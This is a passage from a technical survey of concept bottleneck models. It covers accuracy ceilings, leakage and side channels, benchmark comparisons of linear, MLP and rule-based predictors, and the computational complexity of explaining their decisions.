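The side channel in the last row of the table gives each class one extra number computed from the image. Training switches it off at random to stop the model from depending on it too much. Kalampalikis and colleagues use Shapley values to compare the two sources of information, and on Fashion-MNIST the concepts account for 80% of the total. A second method shuffles the values from one source among the test images and measures the drop in accuracy, which is 59 points for the concepts and 35 for the side channel.

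Both results suggest that the model relies mostly on concepts, but they are averages over all ten classes. For a picture of a shirt, the correct concepts establish only that it is a top. The choice between shirt, T-shirt and pullover must come from the side channel or from leakage, and an average of 80% does not show this.

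## How much accuracy a more expressive predictor adds

A concept bottleneck model can misclassify an image for three reasons. The encoder may get a concept wrong, for example by detecting white fur on a grey animal. The concept set may leave out something that the label depends on. Or the predictor may be too simple to capture the relation between the concepts and the label. A more expressive predictor directly addresses only the third problem, so the accuracy it adds depends on how much of the error comes from that problem.

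### The best possible accuracy from hard concepts

A predictor that sees only hard concepts has to give the same answer to every input with the same combination c. Call that answer f(c). Among the inputs with this combination, a share p(y = f(c) | c) gets the right label, so the overall accuracy is

Σ_c p(c) · p(y = f(c) | c),

where p(c) is how often the combination occurs. The predictor can choose its answer for each combination separately, so the best it can do is always pick the most common label. This gives a ceiling on accuracy:

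ceiling = Σ_c p(c) · max_y p(y | c).

Suppose 100 animals have pointed ears. Some are arctic foxes, and others are dogs or cats with similar fur. The counts are invented.

| Fur | Arctic foxes | Other animals | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither colour | 0 | 20 | other animal | 20 |
| White only | 24 | 6 | arctic fox | 24 |
| Brown only | 21 | 9 | arctic fox | 21 |
| Both colours | 2 | 18 | other animal | 18 |
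| **Total** | **47** | **53** | | **83** |

A predictor that uses only these concepts can reach at most 83% accuracy. The other 17 animals have the same concepts as a larger group with a different label, so separating them would require more information about the image.

The best answers in this table form an exclusive or, which a linear head can't represent, so it must get at least one row wrong. It loses the least accuracy on the "brown only" row, where "other animal" is right for 9 animals and the best answer is right for 21. The best linear head therefore reaches 71%, 12 points below the ceiling.

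Now suppose the encoder gets white fur wrong in 10% of images, whatever the animal. Each of these errors reverses the XOR rule's answer, so its accuracy falls to 0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 17% = 76.4%. The linear head falls only to 67.2%, because white fur doesn't affect the answer of its rule, "white and not brown", when brown fur is present. The more expressive predictor's advantage shrinks from 12 points to 9.2. The three causes of error interact, so how much accuracy a predictor adds depends on how good the encoder is.

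No predictor whose only input is c can exceed the ceiling, not even a large language model. A language model may come close to the ceiling with fewer examples, because it can use outside knowledge of which label usually goes with a combination that is rare in the training data. But Chat-CBM's gain on CUB came from making better use of what the encoder had already detected in the photograph.

The ceiling is hard to measure when there are many concepts. With 112 concepts, nearly every test image may have its own combination. Each combination then has only one label, and the formula gives a meaningless 100%.

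The calculation is easier when every class has a single row of true concept values, as in AwA2 and the cleaned CUB data. If no two classes share a row, the accuracy ceiling with true concepts is 100%, and even a linear head can reach it (see the section on linear heads).

### A score of 0.62 against 0.58

Soft activations can carry much more information than whether a concept is present. Suppose white foxes and white dogs have identical concepts, but a jointly trained encoder gives "white fur" a score of 0.62 for foxes and 0.58 for dogs. Both scores round to "present", so both count as correct detections. A linear head with a weight of 100 and a bias of −60 turns them into +2 and −2, or probabilities of 88% and 12% for "arctic fox". The difference of 0.04 encodes the class, which a reader couldn't learn from the name "white fur".

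Linear heads can even decode several classes from one activation, because the classes compete. Suppose the encoder gives three species scores of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, and the head has weights of −200, 0 and 200 with biases of 118, 0 and −122:

| "White fur" score | Species A | Species B | Species C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | **2** | 0 | −6 |
| 0.60 | −2 | **0** | −2 |
| 0.62 | −6 | 0 | **2** |

Each species scores highest at its own value. A readable predictor therefore doesn't prevent leakage, although weights this large should make a reader suspicious.

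Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. In the example with foxes and dogs, a user might notice that the dog's fur is white and raise the activation for white fur from 0.58 to 1. The score then rises from −2 to 40, and the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to the dog being an arctic fox.

Rounding activations to 0 or 1 removes codes of this kind, but not every code. A jointly trained encoder could still mark "long bill" as present for one species of short-billed bird to help the predictor recognize it. The 112 hard concepts in CUB can carry up to 112 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits. The codes that survive rounding are easier to catch because they appear as errors in the concepts.

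Training can change accuracy even when the type of predictor stays the same. When Koh and colleagues switched their bird model from sequential to joint training, species accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but the share of wrong concepts fell only from 3.4% to 3.1%, or from about 3.8 to 3.5 wrong concepts per bird. Better concept detection may explain some of the gain, and the rest could come from changes in the soft concept values. Concept accuracy can't show whether it does, because it rounds each value to yes or no and so counts 0.58 and 0.62 as the same answer.

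### Paths around the concepts

A side channel, unlike leakage, is an openly declared path around the concepts. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues described a model that passes an extra list of unnamed numbers from the image to a neural predictor, along with the concepts. The Concept Embedding Model (CEM) of 2022 gives every concept two lists of numbers, a for "present" and b for "absent". It mixes them according to the activation c,

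c · a + (1 − c) · b,

and sends the mixtures to a neural network. Both lists depend on the image, so they can carry information that the activation doesn't.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe all such models with one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ_{c,z} p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z).

Here z is whatever the side channel carries, which can be a list of numbers or the choice of a rule for the current input. The Deep Concept Reasoner and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner from the section on input-dependent formulas therefore count as side-channel models.

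To measure how much a model relies on its side channel z, Debot and Marra run it twice. In the second run, they replace p(z | x) with p(z), the average over the training images, so that z carries no information about the current image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images that get the same label in both runs. Havasi and colleagues proposed an earlier measure in 2022, the completeness score, which uses mutual information to estimate how fully the concepts capture what is needed to predict the label. Debot and Marra object that this score can be high even when the model relies heavily on its side channel.

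Making the predictor simpler can make the model as a whole harder to understand. Suppose a linear predictor for the fox rule has a side channel with two numbers, one that is 1 for white foxes and one that is 1 for brown foxes. Adding the two numbers gives the right answer for every row of the fox table. The three concepts already contain all the necessary information, but a linear predictor can't combine them correctly, so training moves the combination into the side channel. An MLP could combine the concepts correctly without the side channel.

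Debot and Marra tested this on two tasks. In one, models classified about 200,000 celebrity portraits using facial attributes that don't fully determine the label. In the other, models added two handwritten digits. The concepts were sufficient for this task, but their relation to the sum was too complicated for a linear predictor. Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their side channels, including those with neural predictors on the digit task, where the side channel was unnecessary.

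The researchers then penalized disagreement between the two runs during training. On the digit task, models with neural predictors became almost independent of their side channels and stayed accurate. Models with a linear predictor or generated rules were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner had the same problem, although in theory its several rules should have been enough. It reached near-perfect accuracy without the side channel only after Debot and Marra changed how it learns rules.

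On the portraits, the penalty could reduce a model's reliance on the side channel with little loss of accuracy. A linear model that predicted whether a person was young scored 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted the model's largest weights, many of which had been on unnamed numbers, to concepts such as gray hair. Randomly switching off the side channel during training, as CREAM does, also raised the SIS, but by less than the penalty did.

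A predictor can have a high SIS even when its concepts have no weight, as in the linear model with two side-channel numbers. If all eight rows of the fox table are equally common, this model predicts "fox" in a quarter of cases. Replacing its side channel with the average makes it predict "other animal" every time, which matches its normal prediction in six of the eight rows, so its SIS is 75%. A fair comparison would subtract the agreement that a constant prediction achieves.

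The estimate is also less precise than Debot and Marra report. They give a 95% confidence interval of 2 points either way for 1,000 test images, but the inequality they use, 2 · exp(−2nε²) = 0.05 for n images and a margin of ε, gives a margin of about 4.3 points. A 2-point margin would require roughly 4,600 images. The SIS covers only the side channel, so it would not detect a class encoded in a concept activation as 0.62 rather than 0.58. Debot and Marra assume that designers prevent such leakage by other means.

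### Comparisons that retrain the encoder

Koh and colleagues used only a linear predictor for birds and only an MLP for knee x-rays, so their results can't isolate the effect of the predictor. The x-ray models compared better with an ordinary network than the bird models did, but this could have little to do with the MLP. Radiologists use the x-ray concepts directly when they assign the grade, so those concepts were unusually well suited to the task.

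Vemuri and colleagues compared several predictors on the same data. They trained the encoder again for each one, on CUB with all 312 attributes, on AwA2 with 85, and on CIFAR-100 with 925 concepts from a language model. The table gives validation accuracy:

| Predictor | CUB | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, soft concepts | 75.2% | 88.8% | 55.4% |
| MLP, soft concepts | 72.6% | 89.2% | 65.0% |
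| Linear, hard concepts ("Boolean") | 63.6% | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Logic gates | 81.1% | 90.0% | 68.5% |

The "Boolean" model rounds the activations and passes them to a linear head. It has no logical rules, so the 6 to 12 points it loses measure the value of soft activations, not the effect of rules. Some of that value is legitimate information about the encoder's uncertainty, and some may be leakage.

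Capacity doesn't explain the order of the other three. The MLP on CUB has 250 hidden units, and 200 are enough to reproduce the 200 class scores of any linear head. It can therefore express everything the linear head can, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. The gap must come from training, for example from overfitting or from what the encoder learned alongside the MLP.

On CIFAR-100, the MLP beat the linear head by 9.6 points, but the linear baseline was weak. Two other models with linear heads in the same comparison, the label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, reached 65.2% and 65.7%. Training the concepts better raised accuracy as much as using the MLP did. The logic gates were still about 3 points more accurate than these models.

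The gates may also help by changing the encoder. In another experiment, Vemuri and colleagues took a trained linear CBM, added a logic module as a second classifier and continued training. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.2% on CUB and from 55.4% to 65.9% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the gain to the encoder also learning from the logic classifier's errors. They don't report a control that adds a second linear classifier and gets the same extra training, so the gain may not require logic.

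Vemuri and colleagues found that concept activations for images of the same species were more alike in the logic model than in the linear model, with an average similarity on CUB of 0.93 compared with 0.86. They interpret this as better alignment with the concepts. But leakage, in which the activations also encode the species, would raise this similarity too, so it is less clear what the encoder learned.

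An earlier section described signs of leakage in the CUB model, whose accuracy dropped sharply when training gave more weight to the concept labels. On the other datasets, raising this weight from 0.001 to 1 also reduced the logic model's accuracy, from 90.1% to 61.5% on AwA2 and from 69.0% to 31.5% on CIFAR-100. Vemuri and colleagues don't report this test for the linear head or the MLP, so it is unclear which predictor gains most from leakage. On SUN, a collection of scenes in more than 500 categories, the logic and linear models both scored about 85%.

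### Comparisons with a fixed encoder

De Santis and colleagues test the predictor more cleanly in their work on mixtures of formulas. They kept the image network frozen, trained the formulas on true concept labels, and rounded yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1. On CUB, the linear, symbolic and MLP versions all detected between 95.2% and 95.3% of concepts correctly, so differences in their task accuracy come almost entirely from the predictor.

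The table gives accuracy in percent. "Rules" means the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, and formula counts are per class. Two columns use reduced concept sets, with 9 concepts for AwA2 and 22 for CUB. CIFAR-10 has more than 100 concepts, labeled automatically.

| Predictor | AwA2, 85 | AwA2, 9 | CUB, 112 | CUB, 22 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 95.3 | 74.1 | 0.5 | 53.5 | 10.3 |
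| One linear formula | 97.6 | 74.2 | 68.6 | 54.6 | 81.5 |
| One symbolic formula | 97.0 | 74.4 | 63.9 | 55.6 | 78.6 |
| One MLP | 97.5 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 56.1 | 81.8 |
| Two rules | 96.4 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 61.0 | 9.8 |
| Two linear formulas | 97.6 | 97.3 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 85.5 |
| Two symbolic formulas | 97.0 | 96.5 | 69.0 | 60.4 | 84.5 |
| Two MLPs | 97.7 | 96.7 | 75.5 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 26.0 | 96.6 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 17.2 |
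| LICEM | 97.6 | 97.5 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| CEM | 97.6 | 97.4 | 81.8 | 77.7 | 87.7 |
| Ordinary network | 97.6 | 97.6 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 87.6 |

Replacing one linear formula with one MLP changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.8 points. On the full CUB data, the linear formula was 13.1 points behind the ordinary network, and the MLP recovered 1.8 of those points. CEM recovered all 13, but did so by letting extra information from the image bypass the concept scores.

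This design may understate what an MLP can do. The predictors learned from true concept labels, so they couldn't learn to compensate for the encoder's typical mistakes. On AwA2, the true labels also contain only 50 different rows, one per class, which gives a predictor few examples of how concepts interact. An MLP trained on the encoder's output might gain more accuracy, but leakage could contribute to that gain.

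On AwA2 with 9 concepts, every predictor scored between 74.1% and 74.5%, whether it was a rule, a weighted sum or an MLP. With so few concepts, many classes must share the same row of concept values. If all 50 classes were equally common, 37 distinct rows would limit accuracy to 74%. More capacity doesn't help, because the concepts needed to separate classes that share a row are missing.

A second formula raised the linear model to 97.3%, because the selector sees the image. For a given combination c, M formulas can offer at most M different labels, so the ceiling becomes

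Σ_c p(c) · (sum of the M largest values of p(y | c)).

In the invented example with 100 animals, two formulas raise this ceiling from 83% to 100% because there are only two labels. On AwA2 with 9 concepts, adding a third, fourth or fifth linear formula did not improve accuracy further, as expected if few rows belong to more than two classes. The gain comes from the information the selector gets from the image, not from a better model of how the nine concepts relate to the animals.

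Expressive formulas added more accuracy when a selector chose between them. Two MLPs beat two linear formulas by 5.5 points on CUB with 112 concepts and by 7 points with 22. This is probably because an MLP can assign almost any label to each combination of concepts, which gives the selector more useful alternatives. If so, the larger gain comes partly from information outside the concepts.

### Why rules failed on large concept sets

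The Concept-based Memory Reasoner scored 0.5% on CUB and about 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the brittleness of long conjunctions. On CUB, the model's encoder predicted 95.1% of concepts correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all 112 concepts right for only about 0.4% of birds.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained models on random subsets of the concepts in CUB and CIFAR-10. As the subsets grew, both rule-based models became less accurate, while the linear models and LICEM became more accurate. Missing information can't explain the drop. When concepts are detected correctly, adding more never lowers the highest accuracy a predictor can reach, because it can ignore the new ones.

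The number of concepts is only part of the problem. On AwA2, which has 85 concepts, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner still scored 95.3%, helped by an encoder that predicted 99.5% of concepts correctly. The Deep Concept Reasoner scored only 26.0% on the same data. The failures also don't show that every rule-based predictor would fail, because the Concept-based Memory Reasoner's training favours long rules.

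### When the shape of the formula matters

Tasks with a known correct formula make it possible to separate the causes of error. De Santis and colleagues included several in which the model predicts a number. Two of these are the pendulum, whose correct formula contains a sine, and the digit arithmetic, whose concepts leave out the operation. The maths problems are short texts with three numbers as concepts and four possible formulas, such as N₀ · (N₁ + N₂). The table gives the average absolute error, so lower is better:

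| Predictor | Pendulum | Digit arithmetic | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear formula | 3.04 | 8.54 | 5.43 |
| One MLP | 2.45 | 8.65 | 4.97 |
| One symbolic formula | 0.33 | 8.58 | 5.12 |
| Four linear formulas | 0.91 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| Four MLPs | 1.00 | 2.89 | 2.16 |
| Four symbolic formulas | 0.27 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
| Correct formula or formulas | 0.24 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| LICEM | 0.77 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
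| Ordinary network | 0.14 | 2.12 | 0.79 |

The pendulum task is the clearest case in these experiments of a predictor that was too simple. Even the correct formula has an error of 0.24 on this task, which must come from misdetected angles. The linear formula's error is 2.80 higher because it has the wrong functional form, and one symbolic formula removes nearly all of that extra error.

In digit arithmetic, all three types of formula have an error of about 8.6 when only one formula is used. With four formulas, the selector can supply the missing operation, and the error falls almost to the level of the correct formulas. In the maths problems, which combine both difficulties, four formulas of any type help, and symbolic ones help most because the correct formulas involve multiplication.

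The MLP's high error on the pendulum is probably due to its small size. It had about 37 symbols, counting every concept, number and operator in the written-out formula. In another test, a larger MLP with 706 symbols and a symbolic formula with only 6 both reached an error of 0.46. The symbolic error rose to 2.12 when the researchers removed sines and similar functions from the search but kept multiplication, and to 3.80 when they allowed only addition and subtraction. Using simpler operators may therefore make the model much less accurate.

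The method used to find a formula also affects its accuracy and length. De Santis and colleagues tried Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection and then replace it with a familiar function. On the maths problems, these networks had an error of 0.96, compared with 1.33 for the usual symbolic search in that experiment. But their formulas contained 891 symbols in total, compared with 25 for the symbolic search.

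### Accuracy for a given size

De Santis and colleagues compared models' accuracy with their complexity, which they measured by counting the symbols in all of a model's formulas. A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They conclude that MLPs are only occasionally on the frontier and that structured formulas usually offer a better trade-off.

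The detailed results support this for single MLPs but much less for mixtures. On four of the five classification tasks, at least one mixture of MLPs was on the frontier by all six size measures, because no model with a countable formula was more accurate. On CUB, two MLPs were 5.5 points more accurate than two linear formulas but had about 120 times as many symbols (about 9.9 million compared with 82,000).

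A predictor can be on the frontier just because it is small, even if it performs poorly. A version of the Concept-based Memory Reasoner with four rules per class scored 0.6% on CUB and was still on the frontier by all six measures. Adding up symbols also treats a weight in a long sum and a number deep inside an MLP as equally easy to read.

### What corrections reveal about the source of accuracy

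Correcting every concept removes the error caused by misdetecting them, so the remaining error comes from missing information, the choice of formula or the predictor itself. De Santis and colleagues added mild noise to the inputs, then replaced a growing share of the concepts with their true values. On the tasks with numerical answers, the symbolic model's error fell to nearly zero. On the classification tasks, the mixture of linear formulas responded best to these corrections among the models whose formulas a reader can list in advance.

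In a harsher test on the numerical tasks, half of each input was noise. The symbolic model and the correct formulas regained accuracy as the concepts were corrected. LICEM had an error of about 100 before any corrections and remained inaccurate even when all its concepts were right. The corrections replaced the concepts, but LICEM still generated its weights from the noisy input. On clean images, generating weights this way had given LICEM a lower error in digit arithmetic than the correct formulas (1.55 compared with 2.67).

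## What a checker can compute from each predictor

People who doubt a decision often want to know how robust it is. If a model labels a bird a goldfinch, they might ask how many concepts would have to change before the label did, which few concepts guarantee the label whatever the values of the others, and what share of all cases that agree on certain concepts get the same label.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes to find the smallest change, the smallest guarantee and the share. The analysis assumes hard concepts and a yes-or-no decision, and it counts every combination of the remaining concepts equally. Some combinations are far more common than others in real birds, so the share describes the predictor rather than the birds. The answers also depend on the encoder.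 Koh and colleagues warn that changing a concept may have no meaningful effect if the model predicts its concepts poorly.

### A linear head by hand

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) works through a linear model with five inputs. The table adds invented bird names to the paper's numbers. The model outputs "goldfinch" if the weights of the concepts present add up to at least 5.

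| Concept | Weight | This bird | Fall in the total if the value flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 5 | present | 5 |
| Streaked breast | −3 | absent | 3 |
| Yellow belly | 2 | present | 2 |
| Long bill | 1 | absent | −1 |
| Crest | −1 | present | −1 |

This bird's total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. The label changes only if the total falls by more than 1, so flipping any one of the top three concepts is enough. If the total were much higher, a checker could flip concepts in the order given in the last column until the label changed. No other choice of the same number of concepts would lower the total more.

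The same ranking gives the smallest set of concepts that guarantees the prediction. The checker fixes the top concepts at their current values and gives the rest whichever values lower the total most. With only "black wings" fixed, the total can fall to 1. Fixing "no streaked breast" as well raises this minimum to 4, and adding "yellow belly" raises it to 6. These three concepts are enough to guarantee "goldfinch", and no smaller set is.

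The ranking doesn't show what share of combinations reach a total of 5, so the checker has to count them. When the bird has black wings, there are 16 combinations of the other four concepts, and 8 of them (50%) reach 5. When it has black wings and no streaked breast, there are 8 combinations, and 7 of them reach 5.

### A tree by hand

The fox tree from the section on symbolic predictors checks for pointed ears, then white fur, then brown fur. A grey cat with pointed ears goes through all three checks and is classified as "other animal". Changing only the cat's fur to white changes the output to "arctic fox".

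In a larger tree, a program can find the smallest change by working back from the endpoints. At each check, it counts the changes needed along the cat's own branch and those needed along the other branch, adds one to the second count for switching branches, and keeps the smaller number.

The cat's path has three checks, but two concepts are enough to guarantee the prediction. The tree never classifies an animal with neither white nor brown fur as an arctic fox, whatever its ears. The path a tree follows always guarantees its prediction, but a shorter guarantee may exist.

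Removing unnecessary concepts one at a time doesn't always find the shortest guarantee either. If an animal has none of the three properties and a checker drops "no pointed ears" first, "no white fur" and "no brown fur" remain, and both are now necessary. But "no pointed ears" would have been enough by itself. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), a program can quickly check a proposed guarantee for a tree, or find one without unnecessary concepts, but finding the shortest one is much harder.

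Counting is easy in a tree because the program follows the matching branch at a check on a fixed concept and averages the two branches at any other check. If only "no white fur" is fixed, all the animals without pointed ears and half of those with pointed ears are "other animal", so the average is 75%.

Adding a true fact to an explanation can also lower the share. Over all eight rows of the fox table, 75% of cases are "other animal", but only 50% of those with pointed ears are, so mentioning the cat's pointed ears makes the explanation longer and weaker.

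### How the work grows

These methods need little work for three or five concepts. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the model. Five classes matter here:

- Polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.
- NP-complete: a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, and most researchers believe that none exists.
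- coNP-complete: a counterexample is quick to check, but ruling out all counterexamples is as hard as an NP-complete problem.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete: even checking a proposed solution can mean ruling out all counterexamples.
- #P-complete: the problem is as hard as counting all the combinations that make a logical formula true, which researchers believe to be harder still.

Barceló and colleagues studied linear models with a cut-off, MLPs with ReLU units, and free binary decision diagrams, which generalize decision trees. In these diagrams, branches can rejoin, but no path checks the same concept twice.

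| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest guarantee | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed guarantee | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The results for decision diagrams also hold for ordinary trees. MLPs are the hardest or tied for the hardest on every question, but neither trees nor linear models are the easiest on all of them. A designer has a reason to prefer a linear head if users ask which concepts settle a decision, but a tree is better if they ask how often similar cases get the same result.

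Counting is hard for a linear head because nearly every combination of concepts can have its own total. But if the weights are small whole numbers, many combinations share a total, and a program can tally how many reach each one. With 112 concepts and whole-number weights between −100 and 100, there are at most 11,201 possible totals. The tally takes about 1.25 million updates, whereas checking each combination separately would take 5 × 10^33 checks. Barceló and colleagues prove that this shortcut works for linear models but not for MLPs, unless #P-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time.

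An approximate share is often enough, and sampling can estimate it for any yes-or-no predictor, including an MLP. The bound that Subercaseaux and colleagues use implies that about 18,400 random combinations give an estimate within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, however many concepts there are. Sampling works badly for rare results, because a result that occurs once in a million combinations will probably not appear in a sample that size. Fast methods for linear models can estimate even very small shares with a small relative error. Barceló and colleagues show that no such method exists for MLPs under standard assumptions.

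### Predictors that the table leaves out

With 200 bird species, the smallest change is still easy to find for a linear head, because a program can compare the predicted species with each of its 199 rivals in turn. The smallest guarantee is harder to find, because it has to hold against all the rivals at once. Suppose the bird has every concept, and each rival has a list of concepts and loses if at least one of them is present. The smallest guarantee is then the smallest set of concepts that includes at least one from every list. Finding it is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete. The advantage of linear heads over trees on this question therefore depends on the number of classes.

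Logic gates can also make a weighted sum harder to check. Suppose a predictor adds up XOR gates, each contributing 1 when its two concepts differ. To guarantee that the total stays below a cut-off, a checker has to show that no combination of concept values reaches it. This is the maximum cut problem from graph theory, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Soft activations cause no difficulty for a linear head if they have a known range. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) proves that ranking the concepts still gives the smallest guarantee for a yes-or-no decision. For predictors with a separate curve for each concept, *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty depends on the type of curve. If the curves are smooth splines (joined pieces of simple polynomials), a checker can compute the smallest change and the smallest guarantee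 in polynomial time. If each curve is a neural network, both can be hard to compute, because even finding the highest and lowest points of one curve can be hard. Restricting the activations to a fixed list of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, removes this difficulty because a program can try them all.

Finding the smallest input change that alters a prediction is much harder when linear models are combined by a vote. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that the problem is NP-complete with only two linear models. With a small, fixed number of decision trees, it takes polynomial time. In the mixtures of linear formulas described earlier, a selector chooses one formula instead of taking a vote, so a checker who accepts that choice has only a single linear head to examine.

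### Guarantees that hold almost always

A full guarantee can require many concepts because it must cover combinations that rarely occur. In another example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, a linear model has 1,000 concepts, all present. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others each have a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 1,250. A full guarantee needs 251 concepts, the first and any 250 of the others. But the first concept alone preserves the answer in at least 99.9999% of combinations, because on average about 500 of the others are present and only 250 are needed.

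Researchers have therefore relaxed the requirement to a chosen share, such as 95%, which makes the explanation shorter but often harder to find. Because adding a true fact can lower the share, as the cat's ears did, a program can't simply drop concepts until the share gets too low. Under this relaxed requirement, even finding a guarantee from which no concept can be removed is NP-hard for a decision tree. For linear models, Subercaseaux and colleagues give a polynomial-time method if the user accepts a small deviation from the chosen share and a small chance of failure.

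*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) avoids the problem by averaging over many decisions. With no concepts fixed, two random rows of the fox table have the same label 62.5% of the time. If the two rows must agree on pointed ears, this rises to 75%. Fixing another concept can never lower such an average, so a program can drop concepts one at a time until no more can be dropped. Bassan and colleagues prove that this takes polynomial time even for neural networks, if the average is taken over a fixed set of examples. But the result describes the predictor as a whole, so it doesn't show which concepts determined the grade of a particular patient's x-ray.

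The comparison between models changes again without this kind of averaging. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that, for linear models, choosing concepts that settle every decision is harder than choosing concepts that settle a single decision, but for trees and neural networks it is easier.

### Whether the worst case matters

Complexity classes describe how the hardest cases scale as models grow, but a predictor over a dozen concepts is small enough to check exhaustively. Twelve hard (true-or-false) concepts have 4,096 combinations, so a computer can quickly write out an MLP's whole truth table. It can then count the combinations that lead to each decision and find the smallest change that alters a given decision. To find the smallest set of concept values that guarantees that decision, it can fix each possible set in turn and look up every combination of the rest, which takes 3^12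 = 531,441 lookups.

Even with 112 concepts, the smallest change that alters an MLP's decision may be easy to find if it involves only a few concepts. There are 112 ways to change one concept, 6,216 ways to change two and 227,920 ways to change three, and a program can try them all. The search is long only when no change of three or four concepts alters the decision, and users have the least reason to doubt those decisions.

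Experience with other models supports the objection. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that guarantees for random forests and some kinds of rule list are hard to compute in theory, but that logic solvers find them efficiently in practice. For a few other models, the existing methods are too slow at large scale. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists neural networks among the models with practical limitations.

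Barceló and colleagues accept that their focus on worst cases is a limitation and suggest looking for properties that better predict difficulty in practice. They offer depth as one such property and prove, under a further assumption, that finding the smallest change is harder for MLPs with 36 layers than for those with 6. This result hardly matters for concept predictors, which tend to be shallow.

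The objection is weaker for guarantees over a hundred concepts. A search that finds no small change can stop after three concepts and still be informative, but a guarantee has to cover every combination of the concepts it leaves out. For an MLP, a large random sample without a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

### What one correction does

A user who corrects a single concept can see the effect by running the predictor again, but how well they could have foreseen it depends on the type of predictor. The table shows the effect of raising "white fur" from 0 to 1. The linear head is 2e + w + b − 2.5, where e is pointed ears, w is white fur and b is brown fur. The rule is the fox rule applied to rounded activations, and the MLP is the "counting" network from the section on MLPs.

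| Pointed ears | Brown fur | Linear head | Rule | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.0, becomes fox | becomes fox | +0.9, becomes fox |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | +1.0, becomes fox | becomes other | +0.2, becomes fox |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.0, stays fox | becomes other | −0.4, becomes other |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | +1.0, stays other | stays other | +0.3, stays other |

In the linear head, the correction always adds 1 to the score, so a user only has to check whether that takes it past the cut-off. The rule has no score, so a correction either reverses the answer or does nothing. In a tree, a correction does nothing unless the concept is on the path the input follows. But if one correction sends the input down another branch, concepts that didn't affect the answer before can start to affect it.

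The other concepts can change both the size and the direction of the effect in the MLP. In the second row, the outputs of the MLP and the rule move in opposite directions, although they agree on all eight combinations of hard concepts.

If the selector takes only the photograph as input, correcting a concept activation doesn't change which formula is chosen. If that formula is a weighted sum, a user who wants to predict the correction's effect has to look up that concept's weight for this photograph, because the weight may differ for another.

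A language model can change its answer between runs even if a correction has no effect. Suppose it answers "fox" in 90% of runs, both before and after a user corrects an irrelevant concept. One run before the correction and one after it will still disagree 18% of the time. A checker therefore has to compare many runs, unless the system always chooses the most likely next token. In Chat-CBM, a correction doesn't change the concepts listed in the prompt if the activation stays on the same side of 0.5. The effect of a correction written as a sentence is harder to predict, because the sentence can change how the model weighs all the other concepts.

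### Formula length as a measure

Some researchers, such as De Santis and colleagues, measure a predictor's readability by the length of its formula. Length is easy to compute and applies to sums, rules and MLPs. It does affect readability, since nobody can read a formula with millions of symbols.

The count depends on which operators the formula may use. Here are three ways to write the fox rule:

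| Formula for "arctic fox" | Symbols |
|---|---|
| e ∧ (w XOR b) | 5 |
| (e ∧ w ∧ ¬b) ∨ (e ∧ ¬w ∧ b) | 13 |
| 2e + w + b − 2wb − 2.5, fox if above zero | 15 |

The counts leave out brackets and the comparison with zero but include multiplication signs. The first formula is the shortest but only helps a reader who knows what XOR means. Someone who knows only "and", "or" and "not" will find the second easier, although it is more than twice as long. In the pendulum task, the correct formula 8 · sin(θ) + 10 has only one more symbol than the formula for a straight line, but that symbol, sin, is a function many people have never used.

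Measuring a rule by its length also counts every concept as one symbol, however vague. The rule "irregular border and unusual colour" is short, but two dermatologists may disagree about which lesions it covers. The non-experts who labelled CUB disagreed even about a concept as simple as a red belly.

A longer formula can be easier to check. A yes-or-no linear head with 112 weights is much longer than a sum of 20 XOR gates, but a checker can find the linear head's smallest guarantee by sorting a single list. Finding it for the sum may require searching through many combinations, because the gates interact.

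Complexity classes capture that difference, but like length, they don't depend on what the concepts mean. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and note that most other definitions refer directly to people.

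## Whether people can follow the decision

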